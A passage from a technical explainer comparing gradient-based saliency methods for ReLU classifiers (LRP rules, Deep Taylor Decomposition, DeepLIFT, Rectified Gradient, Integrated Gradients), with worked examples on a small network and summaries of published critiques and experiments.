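The logit for class A has a fraction too, 4/5, because its positive contributions add up to 5. The signal arriving at the hidden units is therefore 4/5 of the positive weights to class A, or (0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 0). The fractions turn it into (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0), and the positive incoming weights carry it to the inputs:

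- first input: 0.8·1 + 0.8·1 = 1.6
- second input: 0.8·1 = 0.8

Multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives (3.2, 0.8).

Without biases, an active unit's fraction is 1 minus the ratio of its negative input, in absolute value, to its positive input. Negative weights therefore affect the map only by shrinking the whole unit's signal. At unit 2, the second input cancels half of what the first contributes. This gives the second input a negative entry in the gradient, whereas the z+ rule halves the first input's credit. If 0/1 masks replaced the fractions, the positive weights would give (6, 1), which adds up to 7, so conservation depends on the fractions.

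A positive bias can raise the fraction above 1. With a bias of 1, unit 4 has an activation of 2 and a positive input of 1. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra input that receives its own share of relevance, which brings the fraction back to 1.

Like the forward mask, the fractions do not depend on the backward signal, so the pass below the top layer is linear. But the maps of two logits do not add up to the map of their sum, because the rule filters each logit's top weights separately. For logit A plus logit B, the z+ map is (7, 3), while the separate maps add up to about (6.63, 3.37). The difference again comes from unit 2, whose weights to the two classes have opposite signs.

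### Root points and Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues developed Deep Taylor Decomposition to find a mathematical reason for choosing one LRP rule over another. The method explains one unit at a time. It finds a root point, an input at which the unit's activation is zero, and attributes the activation to the differences between the actual input and the root point. Each input's share is its difference times its weight.

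The shares depend on the choice of root point. Unit 2 computes the first input minus the second, so any point with two equal inputs will do:

| Root point | Path from (2, 1) | Shares of unit 2's activation | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | shrink both inputs in proportion | (2, −1) | basic rule |
| (2/3, 2/3) | shrink inputs with positive weights twice as fast | (4/3, −1/3) | γ rule, γ = 1 |
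| (1, 1) | shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1, 0) | z+ rule |
| (1.5, 1.5) | take the shortest path | (0.5, 0.5) | w² rule |

The w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The γ rule, added to LRP in 2019, increases each positive weight by γ times its value. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows.

For hidden layers, Montavon and colleagues choose the path that shrinks only inputs with positive weights. This path stays within the range of possible activations because no input becomes negative. If the unit's bias is zero or negative, the path always reaches a root point, because the unit is inactive once all the positive contributions are removed.

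In a deep network, the method has to decompose each unit's relevance, not just its activation. Montavon and colleagues treat this relevance as the activation times a constant, arguing that the constant depends only weakly on the activations. In the fractional form, the constant is the backward signal. For unit 2 in the small network, it is 1.6 at the actual input. At the root point (1, 1), logit A is 1 and its positive contributions add up to 2, so the constant would be 2 · 1/2 = 1 instead of 1.6, which makes the approximation rough even in this small network.

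### The objection to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that deep Taylor decomposition does not support the rules derived from it. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and they prove that working layer by layer does not relax this requirement. They computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network, and every rule they tested, including the z+ rule, put some root points in a different region from the input. This counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in trained classifiers.

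Their other argument concerns whether root points move with the input. At each layer, Deep Taylor Decomposition differentiates the relevance of the layer above, and that relevance depends on a root point. If the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, their derivatives are zero, and the map is essentially the gradient times the difference between the image and its root point. For a root point of zero, this is gradient × input. This result is a problem for Deep Taylor Decomposition because the method was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

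If a root point moves with the input, its rate of change affects the derivative of the relevance. Suppose the logit has gradient g with respect to an activation a, and the root point is always 0.9a. The relevance is g·(a − 0.9a) = 0.1·g·a, and its derivative is 0.1·g instead of g. Replacing 0.9 with another number changes the factor of 0.1, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any saliency map.

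That conclusion applies to the theory in its most general form. Montavon and colleagues also ask for root points with zero relevance, which excludes the 0.9a example. Their conditions still leave a lot of freedom, since all four root points in the table bring unit 2 to zero without making any input negative, yet they lead to four different maps. Deriving the z+ rule consistently therefore requires first choosing the path that produces it.

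Arras and colleagues defended the rule on the grounds that its maps picked out the objects that questions about an image referred to. Sixt and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the rule loses information about a network's later layers through rank-one convergence, and Arras and colleagues suggested that this might matter mainly in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47% of questions correctly. The maps changed clearly with the question but not visibly with the answer they were supposed to explain. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features and so changes the activations that the rule uses. Picking out the right object is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the answer.

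LRP users have also begun to mix rules, commonly applying the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the resulting maps change with the class, but point out that the basic rule can only rescale a fixed pattern from the convolutional layers, for example in each cell of an 8×8 grid.

### Learning the direction from data

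PatternNet and PatternAttribution (both 2018) use data to decide how to distribute a unit's signal over its inputs. According to Sixt and colleagues, both methods start from the idea that a layer's input mixes signal with noise. Suppose the first input of the small network is a signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. Unit 2 recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weight of −1 on the second input cancels noise even though that input carries no signal.

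Both methods estimate a pattern p_j for each unit, which describes how the inputs vary with the unit's signal:

$$p_j = \frac{C\, w_j}{w_j^{T} C\, w_j} .$$

Here w_j contains the unit's incoming weights, and C is the covariance matrix of its inputs across the data. If signal and noise are independent and each has variance 1, the pattern of unit 2 is (1, 0). PatternNet replaces the weights (1, −1) with this pattern in the backward pass. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its entry in the pattern, which also gives (1, 0).

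In this case, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both agree with the z+ rule, but because of the data, not the signs of the weights. If the two inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the pattern would be (0.5, −0.5). PatternNet would keep the negative entry, while PatternAttribution would give (0.5, 0.5), the same as the w² rule. In Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution corresponds to choosing a root point along the pattern. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it requires data and assumes that a linear pattern captures the signal.

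### How DeepLIFT keeps both signs

DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the logit and its value at a reference input. Its main version, the Rescale rule, has the same form as LRP's basic rule but replaces each contribution with its change from the reference. Ancona and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to multiplying the input's change by a modified gradient, which replaces the ReLU's slope with the change in the unit's activation divided by the change in its weighted sum. With a reference of zero and no biases, this ratio is the forward mask, so DeepLIFT gives (6, −2) for class A, as gradient × input does.

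Other references or biases change the result. In the earlier example with h = max(1 − i₁ − i₂, 0) and y = 1 − h, the gradient is zero at (1, 1). But between a reference of (0, 0) and this input, the weighted sum of h falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The signal of −1 from the output becomes −1/2 at h, and the weights of −1 turn it into 1/2 at each input. The output of 1 is therefore divided equally between the two inputs.

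DeepLIFT also distinguishes the positive and negative parts of each unit's change from the reference and keeps a separate backward signal for each. An input that rises above its reference adds to the positive part of units it reaches through positive weights, and to the negative part of those it reaches through negative weights. For such inputs, as Sixt and colleagues write the rule for a layer of weights,

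$$s^{+}_{\text{lower}} = (W^{+})^{T} s^{+}_{\text{upper}} + (W^{-})^{T} s^{-}_{\text{upper}},$$

where W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative weights. The rule for inputs that fall below their reference is analogous. The negative weights let the two signals mix, so evidence that passes through two negative steps still reaches the input, as in the example with h. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing and let each signal travel only through weights of its own sign, DeepLIFT showed the same rank-one convergence as the z+ rule.

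## Thresholds on the backward signal: Rectified Gradient

Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) selects backward signals by size as well as sign, while DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule select signals or weights only by sign. In RectGrad, a ReLU unit passes its backward signal down only if the signal multiplied by the unit's activation exceeds a threshold τ. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) introduced the rule in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to remove noise from gradient maps, based on a hypothesis about where the noise comes from.

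### Irrelevant features and active units

In a ReLU network, a path from a pixel to the logit contributes to the gradient only if every unit on it is active. So if a background pixel has a nonzero gradient, every hidden layer must contain at least one active unit that responds to that part of the image. Kim and colleagues add two empirical premises, that background features matter much less to the decision than object features and that trained networks nevertheless keep both active. From this they hypothesize that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs in the forward pass.

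They compared background and object in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They occluded activations in the intermediate layers in random order and measured the gap between the logit of the image's class and the largest other logit. On average over 50 random orders, occluding activations on the object affected this gap more than occluding those on the background, which supports the premise about relevance.

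The other premise has weaker support. Kim and colleagues inspected the feature maps of some example images and judged that the network kept object and background features about equally often. They did not measure this, leaving it to future work. They also take the cleaner gradient maps of adversarially trained networks as evidence that ordinary training does not drop features according to their relevance.

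Kim and colleagues also tested whether a gradient map can highlight pixels that do not help to tell the classes apart. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on the result. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, against 74.6% for the same architecture trained on the original images. The gradient maps were clearly nonzero in the patch, even in an 8×8 part where no first-layer filter window reaches pixels outside the patch.

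The gradient measures sensitivity, and a network can be sensitive to a pixel that carries no information about the class, so such maps can be accurate even though Kim and colleagues call them untruthful. When they repeated the experiment to compare saliency methods, they used the same patch for all images. Pixels that never change act like biases, so making the network insensitive to them would do little to reduce the training loss. If the second input of the small network had been 1 in every training example, that input could not have helped to distinguish A from B, but its gradient of −2 for class A would still be correct.

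The experiment therefore shows that a network can be sensitive to features that are irrelevant to its task. This complicates the case for a new backward rule, because if networks do carry background features forward, a noisy gradient map is accurate, and a map with the noise removed measures something other than the network's sensitivity.

### Rival explanations of the noise

Kim and colleagues discuss three earlier explanations for the noise and object that nobody had rigorously verified them. One is that the scattered pixels really are crucial to the network's decision. The patch is a counterexample, since the network can classify an image without any information from it. Kim and colleagues accept that some of the noise may still correspond to relevant features.

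Another explanation is that the noise comes from abrupt changes in the gradient between linear regions, which may make the gradient at one image a poor guide to the gradient at nearby images. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradients of many randomly perturbed copies of the image. If the abrupt changes were the main cause of the noise, averaging should remove most of it. In the 2019 tests, however, SmoothGrad still gave non-trivial attribution to the patch.

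The remaining explanation is saturation, where the logit can become almost flat near the image, giving important features a small gradient. This explains why a map can be dark where it should be bright, but not why the background is bright. Methods designed to deal with saturation gave mixed results on the patch. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, gave the patch a non-trivial amount of attribution, while DeepLIFT gave it little. Saturation and irrelevant active features can occur together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

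Active units explain why a background gradient is nonzero, but not why it is large. To investigate this, Kim and colleagues tracked the signal backward through Inception v4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Background signals were relatively small in the upper layers and grew as successive layers multiplied them on the way down. They concluded that thresholding only the finished map is too late, and that the backward pass should remove weak signals at every layer.

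### The rule

Let s_i be the backward signal arriving at ReLU unit i from above, a_i the unit's activation, and t_i the signal that leaves the unit on its way down. Then

$$t_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } a_i s_i > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues call the product a_i·s_i the unit's importance score. The score only decides whether the signal passes and does not change its value. Layers of weights and pooling layers work as in ordinary backpropagation. For class A in the small network, the scores are 3, 2, 0 and −1:

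| Hidden unit | Activation | Arriving signal | Score | Signal passed at τ = 0 | Signal passed at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With τ = 0, units 1 and 2 pass their signals and the map is (3, −1), as in Guided Backpropagation. With τ = 2, only unit 1 passes its signal, because a score must exceed the threshold and unit 2's score only equals it. Unit 1's incoming weights are (1, 1), so the map is (1, 1).

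The input step multiplies each entry by the input feature's value and replaces negative results with zero. It turns (3, −1) into (6, −1) and then (6, 0). With τ = 2, the map after this step is (2, 1). For class B, the scores are 6, −1, 0 and 1, so τ = 2 again leaves only unit 1, now with a signal of 2. The map is (2, 2) before the input step and (4, 2) after it. The final map is twice the one for class A, so the two would look identical once scaled to the same brightness.

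In practice, Kim and colleagues set τ to the q-th percentile of the scores in each layer, calculated separately for each image. If q is 98, about 2% of the units in a layer pass their signals. This prevents a threshold that suits one layer from blocking the whole signal in another. It also makes the selection independent of the logit's scale. With a fixed threshold of 2, multiplying logit A by ten would change the scores to 30, 20, 0 and −10, and unit 2 would then pass its signal. A percentile is multiplied by the same factor as the scores, so the same units are selected.

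### Why the score includes the activation

Kim and colleagues justify the score with a linear example whose output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, plus a bias. At the activations (3, 2, 1, 0), each of four possible criteria selects a different unit:

| Criterion | Values | Unit selected |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Signal | 1, 10, −100, 1000 | 4 |
| Absolute value of the product | 3, 20, 100, 0 | 3 |
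| Product | 3, 20, −100, 0 | 2 |

Selecting by signal picks the fourth unit, which is inactive and contributes nothing. Selecting by absolute value picks the third, which has the strongest influence but lowers the output. Kim and colleagues also reject selection by absolute value because a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, and they want the units that raise the logit most.

The Rectified Gradient paper extends the argument to deeper networks by induction. Once the rule has found the influential units in one layer, the paper treats the logit as approximately a linear function of those units and applies the same selection one layer down. This approximation ignores whatever the blocked units contribute. Like the backward mask, the rule therefore misses evidence that reaches the logit through two negative steps.

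Some later papers describe the threshold as if it applied to the signal alone. According to Sixt and colleagues, the method sets the lowest q percent of the gradient to zero. *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2019) also calls τ a threshold for gradients, although its equation contains the product of activation and signal. These descriptions may only be shorthand, but implementing them literally would give different maps. In the small network, the strongest signal for class A is the 3 at unit 3, which is inactive, and passing only that signal gives (−3, 3). Applying the forward mask first leaves unit 2 with the strongest signal and gives (2, −2). Under the actual rule, unit 1 has the highest product, which gives (1, 1).

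### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation as special cases

Kim and colleagues prove that their method generalises both older rules, provided that these also include the input step. For Guided Backpropagation, τ has to be zero. An activation after a ReLU is never negative, so the product a_i·s_i is positive exactly when a_i and s_i are both positive. The activation is positive exactly when the unit's weighted sum z_i is positive. Writing 1[…] for a factor that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not,

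$$\mathbf{1}[a_i s_i > 0] = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0].$$

The right-hand side is the forward mask times the backward mask, so both methods pass the same signal at every ReLU. They also use the same weights, so the same signal reaches the input.

DeconvNet requires a change to the score. Adding a small positive number ε to every activation makes a_i + ε positive at every unit, whether or not it is active. The sign of the product then depends only on the signal:

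$$\mathbf{1}[(a_i + \varepsilon)\, s_i > 0] = \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0].$$

This is the backward mask alone. In the small network, unit 3's score becomes 3ε, which is positive, so its signal of 3 passes and the map is (0, 2), the same as DeconvNet's.

The generalisation is looser here, because no choice of τ turns the unmodified rule into DeconvNet in general. Inactive units all have a score of 0, so a threshold of zero or more blocks all their signals, whereas DeconvNet lets the positive ones through. A negative threshold lets all their signals through, including the negative ones that DeconvNet blocks.

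Rectified Gradient also differs from the older rules in that a high threshold can reduce the inner product between the signal and the activations of the layer below. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) group it with Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule as methods whose filtering increases this inner product. They apply the threshold to activation times signal and set τ at the 90th percentile. Without biases, the inner product equals the sum of the scores of the units that pass. For class A, it is 4 for the gradient, 5 for τ = 0 and 3 for τ = 2. It increases only if the negative contributions removed outweigh the positive ones, which a high threshold does not guarantee.

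### What happens as the threshold rises

Kim and colleagues varied q for three ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies. The maps were incomprehensible at q = 0 and improved greatly up to q = 20. They hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80, and became sparser above that.

The long plateau probably comes from zero activations. Most units in a ReLU network are inactive for a given image, so most scores are exactly zero. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 15 have negative scores, 70 have a score of zero and 15 have positive scores. Any q between about 15 and 85 then gives τ = 0, and the rule is the same as in Guided Backpropagation. Kim and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits their observation that maps on the plateau resemble Guided Backpropagation × input. The explanation also implies that the plateau would shrink or disappear with an activation function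 that rarely outputs exactly zero.

The same reasoning can explain the poor maps at q = 0. The threshold is then the lowest score in the layer, which is usually negative. Inactive units have a score of 0, which is above the threshold, so they pass their signals and the backward pass masks almost nothing.

Above the plateau, τ becomes positive and the rule starts to block units that support the class. In the layer of 100 units, roughly ten of the 15 supporting units would remain at q = 90, five at q = 95 and two at q = 98. For the photographs, maps made with q between 80 and 90 showed the butterfly together with flowers or grass, while those made with q above 95 concentrated on the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the plants may help the network recognise the butterfly and that the spots may have influenced it most. They chose q = 98 for their comparisons with other methods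 on ImageNet.

### Borders and pooling layers

Kim and colleagues add two techniques to improve the maps' appearance. One is the padding trick, which sets the signal along the border to zero before it passes back through a padded convolution. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the output keeps the same size. If zero is an unusual value for that input, units along the border can have very high activations and therefore high scores, and the rule can select the border instead of the object. The trick could make features near the edge of the image too faint, but Kim and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem.

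A hard threshold makes maps look rough. The proportional redistribution rule, taken from Deep Taylor Decomposition, smooths them by changing how the signal passes back through max-pooling. It divides the signal among the pooled units in proportion to their activations instead of following the pooling switches. If two pooled units have activations of 3 and 1 and the arriving signal is 4, the switch sends all 4 to the first unit, while the proportional rule sends 3 to the first and 1 to the second. However, the signal then also reaches units that did not determine the pooled value.

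### Results on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Kim and colleagues compared Rectified Gradient with other methods on small CIFAR-10 networks. Rectified Gradient's maps are sparse, and sparsity alone could reduce noise, so the researchers also thresholded the other methods' finished maps to make them similarly sparse.

On images with the random patch, Rectified Gradient with proportional redistribution put the least attribution inside the patch. The version without redistribution did about as well as DeepLIFT, and the remaining methods did worse. Rectified Gradient also put less attribution on the background of the 100 outlined images than any other method, and its maps varied least between neighbouring pixels.

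The background test assumes that a good map should avoid the background. Kim and colleagues' occlusion experiment supports that assumption for these images, but the test would penalise a correct map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the background snow.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the methods rank pixels usefully. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) replaces the pixels ranked most important with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. Keep and Retrain (KAR) replaces the least important pixels instead, so a good ranking should keep accuracy high. They altered between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained three networks at each of five levels. The table summarises the accuracy curves as areas, and lower is better in both columns.

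| Ranking method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

Rectified Gradient has the best score in both tests, but its lead over gradient × input in ROAR is only 0.0023, which could easily be chance with three networks per level and no reported uncertainty. Its much larger lead in KAR shows that the selected pixels contain a lot of information about the class, since a new network can learn from them. But because KAR tests this new network, the result doesn't establish whether the original network used those pixels.

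### Does the map depend on the class?

Kim and colleagues also wanted to show that Rectified Gradient avoids a known weakness of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps change little from class to class. They altered ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method, a standard adversarial attack, until Inception v4 predicted a different class. Because a person could not see the changes to the photographs, they reasoned that the map should stay the same if a method merely reproduced the image.

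The Rectified Gradient maps often changed a lot, and in the examples shown, they were the only maps that matched the new class labels. In some cases they changed little, but so did the other methods' maps. Kim and colleagues concluded that Rectified Gradient is at least as class-sensitive as the alternatives. They added that the image-recovery theorem of Nie and colleagues does not apply to Rectified Gradient, because the product of activation and signal is not Gaussian and τ varies between layers.

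However, the attack changes activations throughout the network as well as the class. A small change in activation can push a unit's score across the threshold and switch its whole signal on or off. A direct test keeps the image fixed and changes only the logit to be explained.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) ran such a test on the classifier VGG-16, comparing each image's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. The average correlation was 0.99 for both Rectified Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and 0.44 for the gradient. This is strong evidence against the earlier conclusion. In the same year, Sixt and colleagues found that Rectified Gradient's maps also do not depend on the parameters of the network's later layers.

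Khakzar and colleagues also tried a variant that compares the absolute value of the score with τ, so that units with strong negative contributions can also pass their signals. At τ = 0, this gives the ordinary gradient instead of Guided Backpropagation. The variant lowered the correlation between the two classes' maps to 0.72. In photographs containing several kinds of object, the map's maximum fell on the explained object in 59.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% under the original rule.

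Kim and colleagues had tested a similar variant, which used the signed score in the last layer and the absolute value below it, but rejected it because its example maps often missed important features or highlighted the background. Khakzar and colleagues' results suggest that the original rule loses much of its class sensitivity because it discards negative contributions, not just because it is selective. The variant they tested is still less class-sensitive than the plain gradient, and they caution that even gradient maps look similar across classes for many images.

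### Dark pixels and the input step

The input step has a simpler flaw, which Brocki and Chung came across in 2019 while studying a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They trained it on photographs of faces and made saliency maps for how strongly an image's code expressed a concept such as "smiling", rather than for a logit. Dark eyeglasses often stayed dark in the maps, while bright teeth stood out too much. They then inserted black squares into some photographs and blue squares into others. The codes distinguished images with a square from those without one equally clearly for both colours, but the saliency map highlighted the blue square and only parts of the black square's edges. At the time, they blamed the way the gradients were computed.

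In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) traced the problem in Rectified Gradient to multiplication by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever signal reaches it. They demonstrated this on 4,000 photographs, half of which had a black box added at random. A small classifier learned to detect the box with 99.8% accuracy. Since nothing else distinguished the two groups, a good map should highlight the box, but Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside it a score of 0.

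Rescaling the pixel values shifts the problem to another colour. ImageNet classifiers often use values from −0.5 to 0.5, where zero is a medium grey. With this scale and ResNet50, Rectified Gradient suppressed the grey plumage of great grey owls.

To fix this, Brocki and Chung leave out the multiplication and show the signal that reaches the input. The map then highlighted the black box, and dark sunglasses and grey owls also showed up better. In the small network with τ = 0, this gives (3, −1), the ordinary Guided Backpropagation map.

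The objection applies equally to gradient × input and to LRP. Whether the zeros are an error depends on what the map should show. Gradient × input compares the image with an all-zero reference. A black pixel equals that reference, so a contribution of zero makes sense, but it cannot explain a classifier that detects black boxes. Which shade has the value zero also depends on how the pixel values are scaled, which has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

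Even without the multiplication, the method still depends on brightness, because the hidden units' scores include their activations. If a first-layer filter covers only pixels with the value 0, its output before the ReLU equals its bias. When τ is zero or above, the unit can then pass a signal back to those pixels only if the bias is positive.

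## One formula for all the rules, and where it fails

Between one layer and the next, all these methods do the same two things. They adjust each backward signal at its unit and then send it down through weights. Let s_j be the signal arriving at unit j. The signal at a unit i one layer below is then

$$s_i = \sum_j \tilde{w}_{ij}\, F_j\, B_j\, s_j .$$

The symbol w̃_ij stands for the weight from i to j, or for whatever a method uses in its place. The forward factor F_j depends only on the forward pass, and the backward factor B_j depends on the arriving signal. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the explained logit and ends with an input step.

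For class A in the small network, the methods make these choices:

| Method | Weights | Forward factor | Backward factor | Signal at the input | Input step | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all | 1 if active, else 0 | 1 | (3, −2) | none | (3, −2) |
| DeconvNet | all | 1 | 1 if s > 0, else 0 | (0, 2) | none | (0, 2) |
| Guided Backpropagation | all | 1 if active, else 0 | 1 if s > 0, else 0 | (3, −1) | none | (3, −1) |
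| Rectified Gradient, τ = 2 | all | 1 | 1 if a·s > τ, else 0 | (1, 1) | multiply by input, zero negatives | (2, 1) |
| Basic LRP | all | activation ÷ weighted sum | 1 | (3, −2) | multiply by input | (6, −2) |
| z+ rule | positive only | activation ÷ positive input | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | multiply by input | (3.2, 0.8) |

A logit has no ReLU, so both factors are 1 there for every rule except z+, which applies its fraction to the logit too. Max-pooling also fits the formula if we treat it as a layer of weights that the forward pass sets to 1 at the switch and 0 elsewhere.

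The final maps can differ because of the backward pass, the input step, or both. Without biases, the ratio of activation to weighted sum is the forward mask, so the gradient and basic LRP have the same signal at the input and their final maps differ only in the input step. A comparison of the backward rules alone should therefore use the signals at the input or apply the same input step to every method.

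Some of the choices overlap. When a rule uses only positive weights, a signal that starts at 1 never becomes negative, so adding a backward mask to the z+ rule would change nothing. But a backward mask alone does not prevent negative values, since Guided Backpropagation has one and still produces a −1.

The formula also helps interpret experiments that compare two rules. Khakzar and colleagues paired each rule that favours positive signals with a counterpart that does not. They paired Guided Backpropagation with the gradient, which differs only in the backward factor. They paired the z+ rule with basic LRP, which restores the negative weights but also changes the forward factor, so a difference between these two maps cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

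The γ rule, which strengthens the positive weights, lies between the two LRP rules. With γ = 1, its map for class A is about (4.15, −0.15).

### Fixed matrices and changing ones

If every backward factor is 1, the image determines all the matrices in the backward pass, and the map is a product of those matrices applied to the starting signal. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write LRP-type methods this way, as products of modified gradient matrices. They use the products to bound the size of a map's entries, then derive from those bounds how fast an average over many altered copies of an image approaches its expected value.

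Their constants for a version called LRP-β do not depend on the size of the weights, unlike those for the gradient and the ε rule. This may be because, under the αβ rule, the absolute values of the shares that a unit passes down add up to at most α + β, whatever the weights. The basic rule's shares have no such limit, and the limit for the ε rule rises with the weights.

Rules that use backward masks or thresholds cannot be written as a fixed product of matrices. Nie and colleagues write DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation for deep networks as nested functions that apply the function h at every layer. One can still write down the matrices after a backward pass, but they are specific to the logit that the pass explained.

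### Rules that do not fit

Rectified Gradient fits the table only because its backward factor contains the activation. At τ = 2, the rule can't be written as a forward factor that depends only on the activation times a backward factor that depends only on the signal. A unit with activation 3 and signal 1 passes its signal, so the backward factor for a signal of 1 is nonzero. A unit with activation 1 and signal 3 also passes its signal, so the forward factor for an activation of 1 is nonzero. A unit with activation 1 and signal 1 would then pass its signal too, but its score of 1 is below the threshold. The two factors can be separated only at τ = 0, where the rule is Guided Backpropagation.

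The percentile version departs further from the formula because its threshold depends on all the scores in the layer. Changing one unit's score can therefore affect whether another unit passes its signal.

The αβ rule rescales positive and negative weights by different amounts instead of removing them. With α = 2 and β = 1, it multiplies logit A's positive weights by 1.6 and its negative weight by 4, which turns (1, 2, 3, −1) into (1.6, 3.2, 4.8, −4). A single forward factor cannot scale the two signs differently, so the rule would fit only if the formula had one forward factor for positive weights and another for negative weights. The formula would still be linear in the signal.

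PatternAttribution uses data to compute replacements for the weights. In the earlier example, where the first input is signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone, it replaces unit 1's weights (1, 1) with (0.6, 0.4). The original weights are equal but their replacements differ, so no filter that depends only on the weights can produce them. We can put the new values in the formula in place of w̃, but the formula does not specify how to compute them.

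DeepLIFT uses two signals per unit, one for positive changes and one for negative changes. Under the Rescale rule, the two signals are always equal because the ReLU multiplies both by the same ratio, so one signal is enough. They can differ under DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, which measures how the positive and negative parts of the change each affect the activation. It measures each part's effect twice, once with that part added first and once with it added last, and averages the two results.

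Take unit 2 with a reference of zero. The first input adds 2 to its weighted sum, and the second subtracts 1:

- Adding the 2 first raises the activation from 0 to 2, and adding it last raises it from 0 to 1. The average is 1.5.
- Subtracting the 1 first leaves the activation at 0, and subtracting it last lowers it from 2 to 1. The average is −0.5.

The ReLU therefore multiplies the positive part's signal by 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the negative part's by 0.5. Doing the same at the other units gives a map of (3.5, 0.5) for class A, whose entries add up to the logit. Unit 3 contributes to the map although it is inactive, because its two inputs have opposite effects that cancel in its activation. In a deeper network, the two signals have to travel down separately and mix at each negative weight, so one number per unit cannot represent them.

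### Replacing the slope of the nonlinearity

An older unification changes only the slope of the nonlinear function. Ancona and colleagues start from the fact that a derivative is a sum over paths. Each path from an input to the logit contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes at the units it crosses. In the small network, the paths from the first input to logit A contribute 1 through unit 1, 2 through unit 2 and nothing through the other two, which gives the gradient of 3. Ancona and colleagues replace the slope by a function g of the unit's weighted sum z:

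$$\frac{\partial^{g} f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big( \prod w \prod g(z) \Big).$$

If g is the ordinary slope, the formula gives the gradient. The ε rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule each replace the slope with a ratio. Using those ratios for g gives the two methods, after a final multiplication by the input for the ε rule and by the input's difference from the reference for Rescale.

Software such as TensorFlow already computes the sum over paths, so a user only has to override the slope of the nonlinear function. The method then works for any network that the software can train. Backward masks and thresholds also act only at the ReLU, so they can be implemented the same way. The z+ rule requires changes to the layers of weights as well.

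Integrated Gradients and occlusion are in the same comparison, but they require gradients at more than one point. Setting only the first input to zero lowers logit A by 1, and setting only the second to zero raises it by 2, so the occlusion map is (1, −2). Ancona and colleagues write each entry as the input times the average gradient as that input goes from zero to its actual value. For the first input, which is 2, the gradient is −2 over the first half of this range and 3 over the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the entry is 1.

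With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (6, −2) on the small network, because the gradient stays the same as the whole input shrinks towards zero. Gradient × input, the ε rule with a negligible ε, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all give the same map. The four methods differ only when the network has biases or an activation function other than ReLU, or when the reference is not zero.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are especially similar. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. With one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods give identical results. With more layers they can differ, because a product of averages generally doesn't equal the average of the products.

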